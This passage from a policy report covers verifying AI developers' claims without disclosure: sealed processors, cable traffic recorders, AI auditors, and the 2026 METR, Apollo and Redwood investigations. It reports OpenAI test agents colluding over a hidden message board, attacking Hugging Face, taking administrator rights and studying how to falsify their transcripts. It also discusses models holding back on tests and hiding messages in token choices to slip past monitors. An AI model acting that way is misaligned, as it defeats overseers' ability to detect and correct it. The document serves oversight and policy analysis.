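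Honest reruns may not match exactly either, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An inspector who tolerates such differences also gives a cheat some room to hide changes. This problem is shrinking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that runs of a finished model on the same hardware with the same settings can already match to the last bit. It also reports that in 2026 DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

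Anyone who repeats the training needs the weights, the code and the data, which are everything a rival would want. The rerun therefore has to take place on machines that hide these from the inspector and output only whether the results match.

### Sealed processors

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that runs known code on data its operator can't read. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. A remote inspector can check the signature and know which program ran. Larkfield could rerun its training or test its model in an enclave and give the inspectors only the signed result.

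This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that the protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. Companies already sell the hardware, so enclaves are the most mature of these techniques. But the inspector has to trust the manufacturer and the chip as well as the mathematics. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware, and a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite concluded that no single check on a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary. This limitation may not matter much when a national regulator inspects a company, but it would matter a great deal if a Chinese inspector had to rely on an American chip in an American building.

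### Recording everything that crosses the wall

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and each side supplies some of its parts and watches the other side's:

1. The device overwrites any part of a data packet's addressing information that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines them.
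2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal by their timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter diverts some of the light in that fibre to the host, who can check that nothing else is going out.
4. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the original data. A separate, closed computing cluster checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the calculations.

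If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random has a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting, regardless of the total traffic. The inspector never sees the data, but the host has to store all of it for as long as it may need to answer questions.

The host could still get secrets past the device. A language model often has several almost equally good choices for its next word. If the rerun allows small differences, the host can encode a message in these choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is their worst case, and exactly repeatable calculations would remove most of this capacity. The host could also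 send secrets by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day.

If Larkfield had installed such a device before the incident, the inspectors could have used it to check the claim that no copy of the model had left through the cables. But it would not detect a forbidden calculation whose results stayed inside the data centre. The device has not been built. A simulation of part of it handled 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

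### An AI auditor with forty questions

The methods so far can check that a file is the right one, but not whether its contents support the developer's claims. In *Agentic Witnessing*, the auditor is a language model inside an enclave that reads the developer's files and answers an outsider's questions. It may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else. The developer hashes every file beforehand, so it can't change one during the audit, and the developer and the auditor sign a running record of what the auditor read.

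An answer chosen from four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. Four sessions could reveal the whole key, however, so the limit has to apply across sessions. The number of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. The answer to "Did the skill appear only in the last stage of training?" reveals at most two bits but might save a rival months of work. The developer could approve each question first, an option *Agentic Witnessing* suggests.

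The test used 21 published computer-science papers, with their code treated as secret. The outsider, also an AI agent, had the paper and had to check whether the code did what the paper described. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. The verdict was yes for 18 papers, partly for two and no for one. When the outsider had the wrong paper, the verdict was no all 21 times.

The audits were less reliable on questions of judgement. Of the 63 verdicts on whether the code was complete, well made and cryptographically sound, 18 changed when the outsider had the wrong paper, although the code was the same. One codebase passed as complete even though a second AI tool, with full access to it, found that its source files were empty. The second tool disagreed with only 11 verdicts in all, but it ran on the same Google model as the auditor, so it may have missed the same problems. Seven of the 21 audits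 also took more than 40 questions, and would have exceeded the limit in a single session.

The test provides evidence about the auditor's reasoning but not about secrecy, because the enclave was only emulated on an ordinary computer and the auditor sent what it read to Google's model over the internet. A dishonest developer could also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. The signed record would preserve evidence of this but wouldn't prevent it. The auditor can also read only the files it is given. If Larkfield had deleted the unfavorable logs before hashing the rest, the auditor could have answered all 40 questions correctly and still misled the outsider.

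### When the check depends on the outside world

Some facts can't be checked by a computer alone. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız give the example of a company that wants to prove that its secret new drug works. A partner could test a sample in a laboratory, but could also work out the secret from it. Computer scientists call an outside source of answers, such as the laboratory, an *oracle*. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every check that relies on an oracle.

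Their proof uses a huge table in which each row is a possible drug and each column is a test, with a 0 for a pass and a 1 for a fail. Every entry is random. With 40 tests there are about a trillion rows, and each has a one in a trillion chance of being all zeros. The company claims to know a row that is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a method that convinces the partner without revealing the row.
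2. Now take a table with no all-zero row. A cheat picks any row, pretends that it is all zeros, and otherwise follows the honest method.
3. The partner receives exactly the messages that an honest company would send if that row really were all zeros.
4. The real table and the pretended one differ only in that row, so the partner can catch the cheat only by looking it up.
5. To look it up, the partner has to know which row it is, and that is the secret.

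A method that reliably catches cheating therefore reveals the secret to the checker. This remains true even if the checker has much more time than the original calculation took. The same is true of *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI in which a second AI tries to refute the first.

The result assumes that the oracle's answers are random and unrelated to each other. Real laboratory results have patterns, since similar molecules often behave alike, so a zero-knowledge method may still exist for a particular check. The result also doesn't affect checks that are ordinary calculations, such as the proofs about training.

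Chiesa and colleagues get around this by having the oracle sign its answers. The company can then prove that it holds a set of genuine signed results, all of them passes, without showing the results or the drug. At Larkfield, the oracle would be the copy of the bank clearing system. An inspector who tests a forged payment order on it learns the trick. But if the system's makers ran the test and signed the result, Larkfield could prove that the system accepted its order without showing the order to anyone else. The makers would see the order, but they need to see it anyway. The inspectors would have to trust them to sign only real results.

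### What a proof can't cover

| | How much computing | Which code and data | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for the steps it covers | Yes | Its score on a fixed test |
| Repeating the training | Yes, for the logged run | Yes, apart from small changes | No |
| Enclave | Yes, for work done inside it | Yes | Its score on a fixed test |
| Traffic record | Only indirectly | Yes, after a rerun | Only what it did for users |
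| AI auditor | Only what the logs say | Only what the files say | Only what the test records say |

Computing power is an amount, and code and data are files that a developer can hash, but a capability is a prediction about what a model would do in situations that may not have come up yet.

Proving that a model *can* do something is fairly easy, because one success is enough. But the proof also reveals the capability, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts did.

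Proving that a model *can't* do something is much harder. Suppose inspectors let Larkfield's model try 1,000 times to forge a payment order without the stray signing key, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But the model may have held back because it recognised a test, and it may do better next month if somebody gives it better instructions. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the right model made all 1,000 attempts and failed each time, but it couldn't show that the model had good instructions and wasn't holding back.

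All these methods also share a limit with the warhead test, which can show that the ten objects presented are real but not how many more are hidden elsewhere. Larkfield could prove what every chip in its declared data centre did in March while a second copy of the model ran in a rented building across town. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared machines from their design, and better cryptography wouldn't help, because nobody can ask for a proof about a machine they don't know exists. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, satellite images and other outside evidence to find such machines.

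## Outside investigations of AI companies in 2026

The outsiders who inspected AI companies in 2026 had none of these tools. They worked in each company's offices, read the records it gave them and questioned its staff, much as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants. They also had to agree with the company on what they could publish. Their work is the closest anyone has come so far to a field test of whether outsiders can inspect an AI developer without disclosing its methods.

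The best-known case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

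### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was working under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
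4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible as set. But the question also gave OpenAI a chance to share the blame with whoever designed the test.

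The plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how it had chosen them and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR counts about 1,300 transcripts in all, including the agents' raw reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

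The inspectors at first thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that was assigning work to many of the others. If the inspection had ended on schedule, without the extra visits, they might have misunderstood who was organising the cheating.

To test whether the larger dataset was complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, but that many had small gaps, so the dataset covered a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. They had to trust that OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July,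 and says that agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

The number 95 per cent appears in METR's account with three meanings, which are easy to confuse:

- About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.
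- The agents in the investigators' dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board.
- OpenAI estimates that this message board carried at least 95 per cent of the forbidden messages that agents sent through the same internal system.

The investigators couldn't run HPIM, the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, but they read transcripts of what it had done, so it is misleading to say they had no access to 95 per cent of the activity. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the last dataset, 1,074 were from HPIM.

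The investigators could not use HPIM to test whether it would do the same again, or something worse. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

The agreement covered only events from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators' remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's protective measures had worked, whether its planned fixes were any good, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The last omission looks more serious since November, when California sued OpenAI and its attorney general described the attack as one of 80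 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's investigation can't help a court judge that allegation.

### Was it independent?

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information from their report. Where it did so, the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the gap. One such note marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. The report has a *redaction statement* at the top, an evaluator's public note on whether what the company removed matters to the conclusions. In it, METR says that, apart from the marked gaps, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

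Critics replied that no other industry would call this independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the records and could delete parts of the result. It could also decline to invite METR next time. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR concedes that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. These worries affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

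The critics also objected to how the investigators read the evidence. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the attackers' point of view. One described an action without mentioning that it was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes from such admissions that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study".

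The investigators still established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, that some recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and that agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. They also corrected the first public reports, which said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. None of these findings required access to HPIM's weights or training data.

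OpenAI controlled the agenda, as critics say, but that doesn't make the answers wrong, and several of them embarrassed the company. The redaction statement deserves more suspicion.

The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not what it never showed the investigators. It also depends on the questions they agreed to answer. Nobody was asking how HPIM came to behave this way, so the details of its training could hardly be important to the conclusions. The narrower the agreed questions, the more a company can remove without making the statement false.

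### What METR had asked for

METR had published a framework for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wants companies to keep a log of incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and to have outsiders lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. Besides establishing what happened, the investigators should find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly in training, and whether the company's fixes would deal with the cause. The Decoder also lists the access that METR thinks this would take:

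| What METR wanted | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
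| Experiments that retrain a model without some of its data | Nothing, for the same reason |

The investigators had roughly what they needed to find out what happened, but very little of what would explain why. A company worried about trade secrets would divide the list the same way, because the last two rows would show an outsider how it trains its models.

According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, the framework also covers how investigators should share their findings. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. The report from the August investigation came out fairly quickly, 44 days after the end of the period it covered.

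### Companies that could leave without a word

METR had made a different arrangement in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing or permitting it. It concluded that they plausibly could, but only on a small scale and not in a way that would be very hard to stop.

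METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

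Any company could also leave the project without METR telling the public, as long as it left before approving its own material. This may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If six companies took part and the two with the worst findings left, the public would read only about the four with better findings and wouldn't know that two had left. We don't know whether any company left this project.

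After that, the terms improved only in some respects. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) states at the top of its post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents, but only while accompanied and on devices that stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

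Secrecy made sense because a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it, perhaps including an AI agent. But the public has to take OpenAI's word that it has repaired the weaknesses in its working safeguards, since METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

### METR at Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring some in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators said the main obstacle was that the same information can be both valuable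 intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. This goes further than a redaction statement because readers can learn that the evaluator thinks a redaction was unjustified.

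Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay protected. CNA describes them as off limits to METR, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them among the things Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture. A new design might, for example, make a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do. An evaluator who knew about the design could take this into account even without being able to publish it, but one who never saw it might trust the written reasoning too much.

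Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead, which is very close to what inspection without disclosure would mean at Larkfield. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike METR, which Anthropic invited, those inspectors have government authority.

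Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the bottom level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio is at this level, reviewing what Anthropic has written about the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

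Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR is more independent than most evaluators because it accepts no payment for evaluations, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but if it displeased Anthropic, it would lose the access it needs to do its work.

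METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's latest risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews are weak evidence about embedding, because the first appeared five days after the announcement and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year without embedding.

### Four teams at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under September's White House accord. Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

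| Team | What it examines | Main limits | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute | Unpaid, but needs continued access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions | Also promotes its own product, Watcher |
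| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only | Unpaid, but needs continued access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Hopes for a second stage with broader access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

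The newsletter thezvi says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. It also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have not yet agreed on the terms of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

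Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that tough tests do not provoke such subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends building an assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators can confirm or refute. Agreeing on the claims also lets the two sides work out in advance what the evaluators need to see.

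OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulties. It may also keep supporting evidence out of the published reports, which Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But an unfavourable fact about training will often be a trade secret too, so OpenAI could usually find a permitted reason to remove it.

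The rules on talking to staff drew the most criticism. Apollo's team may speak to employees OpenAI approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, much as the OPCW's inspectors record that a host has turned away an observer.

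Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's descriptions suggest that Apollo and Transluce will both have researchers to talk to. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

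This is well short of the "employee-like" access Altman had promised. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluators' teams in many cases. thezvi considers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules to be an evaluator's main job, and notes that none of the four will do it. Still, Apollo's access to training data and unfinished versions of models is more than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had, and it bears on the question of cause, which they had to leave out.

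None of these teams could have reported much by December. Transluce's six weeks would end in the last days of December even if it started on the day of the announcement, and Apollo's four months would run until March 2027.

### The dismissed researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. thezvi, which gives this reason secondhand, takes no position on whether it was justified.

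The three researchers say that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that Altman has retreated from his promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

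Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's is about what the researchers did and the researchers' is about what OpenAI lets evaluators see. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. If they shared information only with evaluators who had promised confidentiality, the harm to OpenAI's trade secrets may have been small, but a company can still reasonably insist on deciding who sees its trade secrets.

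Whoever is right, employees who know about the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. A company can give that instruction without publishing any secrets, and employees may speak more candidly under it than under a list of approved people.

### What reached rivals and the public

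The table that set out what Larkfield might disclose can now be filled in for the Hugging Face attack:

| | That it happened | How strong the capability is | The evidence | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigators** | Knew beforehand | What the agents did, but no new tests of HPIM | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Some context about training |
| **Rivals and the public** | Knew beforehand | The investigators' description | Thirty raw excerpts, plus paraphrases and summaries | Nothing about HPIM's training |

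OpenAI therefore disclosed a lot to the investigators and much less to everyone else, and the public still got answers to the agreed questions. But the report goes beyond those answers and describes at length how hundreds of agents organised themselves, which could interest a rival that wants its own agents to work together.

No leak of a developer's methods through METR has come to light, which is encouraging but not yet strong evidence. METR published ten assessments of companies' models or safety work between March and early November 2026. Even if none of them leaked anything, the true leak rate could be as high as one in four, because at that rate ten assessments would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no leaks. A rival that obtained a secret this way would also be unlikely to announce it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models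 and had later probed its systems, but it believes they reached no sensitive information.

The companies could also choose their inspectors, none of whom worked for a competitor or a foreign government. OpenAI would surely have been less willing to hand over 1,300 transcripts if the investigators had reported to the Chinese government. These cases are good evidence that a company can show its records to a nonprofit it trusts, but they don't test the harder arrangement that an international agreement would need, in which inspectors might work for a rival or a foreign government.

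The investigations also do not show that inspection slows an imitation race. Nobody has compared how fast or how carefully rivals worked before and after METR's report. Companies did visibly copy each other's openness. ITPro describes a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators within days, though OpenAI's evaluators got narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

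## Designs and legal powers for inspecting AI after an incident

In 2026, METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators entered AI companies by invitation, after negotiating what they could see and publish. Researchers have also designed inspections that would run under rules agreed in advance, and some governments can already order a developer to answer questions. But the researchers mostly had treaties in mind, and the lawmakers were mostly thinking of harm to people or property, so their work may not fit a case like Larkfield's, in which no treaty was broken and no money moved.

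### Four design studies

Baker and colleagues based their framework on a literature review, interviews with 18 experts, and their own analysis of how a cheating state might get around each method. They cover only AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they want to check it without exposing models, data or code. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
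|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips are doing | Unsolved technical problems, and states may not trust the supplier |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns of the work | Could be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate computing clusters that both sides trust |
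| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | May not need the other side's consent | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Each layer, once fully built, is supposed to be enough by itself, with the others making up for its failures. If each had, for illustration, a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁶), and the three that rely on people about 78 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for whistleblowing and interviews, because both fail if everyone involved stays loyal. If those two always succeed or fail together, the figure for the three layers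 that rely on people falls to 64 per cent.

In 2024 Scher and Lisa Thiergart concluded, also from the literature and talks with experts, that most of the technology for checking AI agreements needed years of research, but that physical access could often take its place. For example, a chip that reports its own location needs strong protection against tampering, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

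Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, but a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the building, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

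Physical access is a better substitute for technology when inspectors are counting Larkfield's chips than when they are explaining the forgery, since explaining it might expose the training code. Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, the conspirators illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with dummies that had copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These accusations are unproven, but they show why the paper recommends that inspectors check people's credentials and make sure that the machines actually run.

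Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, focuses on restricting research rather than chips. He works from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and ban some research. From a longer list, Scher selects 28 ways to check the research ban: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared organisations, five for monitoring declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. He ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the order is rough.

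Inspectors may miss some research because it can take very little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, or about 10^21 operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest training runs of 2024 used, and far below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. Inspectors are more likely to notice the larger experiments that developers usually need to test whether an idea still works in a big model. But if Larkfield's rivals promised not to imitate it, they could still secretly look for its method on a handful of chips.

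In the newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers draw on past cooperation between rivals to examine how the US and China could turn broad goals for AI into claims that somebody can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In Larkfield's case, a team reading logs in the office would be oversight, a cryptographic proof about the model would be proof, and a recorder on the data centre's cables would be infrastructure. The researchers see the three as complementary and say that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

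They also want the two countries to develop verification tools that both can trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already suggested verification as a suitable subject for joint research, because some other kinds of safety research are more likely to reveal secrets or advance dangerous capabilities. Working jointly would help each country trust the tools, which good engineering by one country alone cannot achieve.

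### From the leak to the agreed questions

The studies' proposals can be assembled into a procedure for Larkfield:

| Step | What would happen | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence suggests that a model has crossed an agreed line | Yes, once governments agree on the line |
| Notification | Larkfield informs a regulator, which alerts other governments if necessary | Partly |
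| Preservation | Larkfield stops deleting logs, checkpoints and test records | Yes, but proving that nothing is missing takes earlier preparation |
| Questions | Larkfield and the regulator write down claims that evidence could confirm or refute | Yes |
| Inspectors | The regulator chooses from a list that it and Larkfield agreed on earlier | Yes within one country; harder between rivals |
| Access | Inspectors start with interviews and records, and see code only if they have to | Yes, but checking code without exposing it needs research |
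| Finding | Inspectors confirm or refute each claim, or say that they can't tell | Yes |
| Reporting | The regulator gets the reasoning; rivals and the public get the answers | Yes |
| Refusal | Refusing access counts as a violation in itself | Only where a law or treaty says so |

The studies disagree about what should trigger an inspection. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability. Such a gain would justify an investigation but prove nothing by itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes investigating only after its standing checks find something unusual. Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, who would report to the verifiers and not to the public. Larkfield's contractor went to a journalist instead, so the public and the inspectors found out at the same time.

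A trigger based on capability would cover Larkfield, unlike one based on damage. But a capability trigger would also let a competitor send inspectors to Larkfield by spreading a rumour. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this kind of abuse by giving the members a few hours to reject a frivolous request, and the same approach would suit a regulator.

Scher, an American researcher, and Dong, a Chinese one, both want developers to preserve evidence. Scher proposes that developers keep auditable records and hand over selected ones on request, perhaps with a cryptographically signed history of their code. Scher considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. She adds that others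 besides the developer could hold them. An order to preserve everything, issued the day after the leak, would protect whatever Larkfield still had, but inspectors couldn't use it to establish that nobody had deleted anything the evening before.

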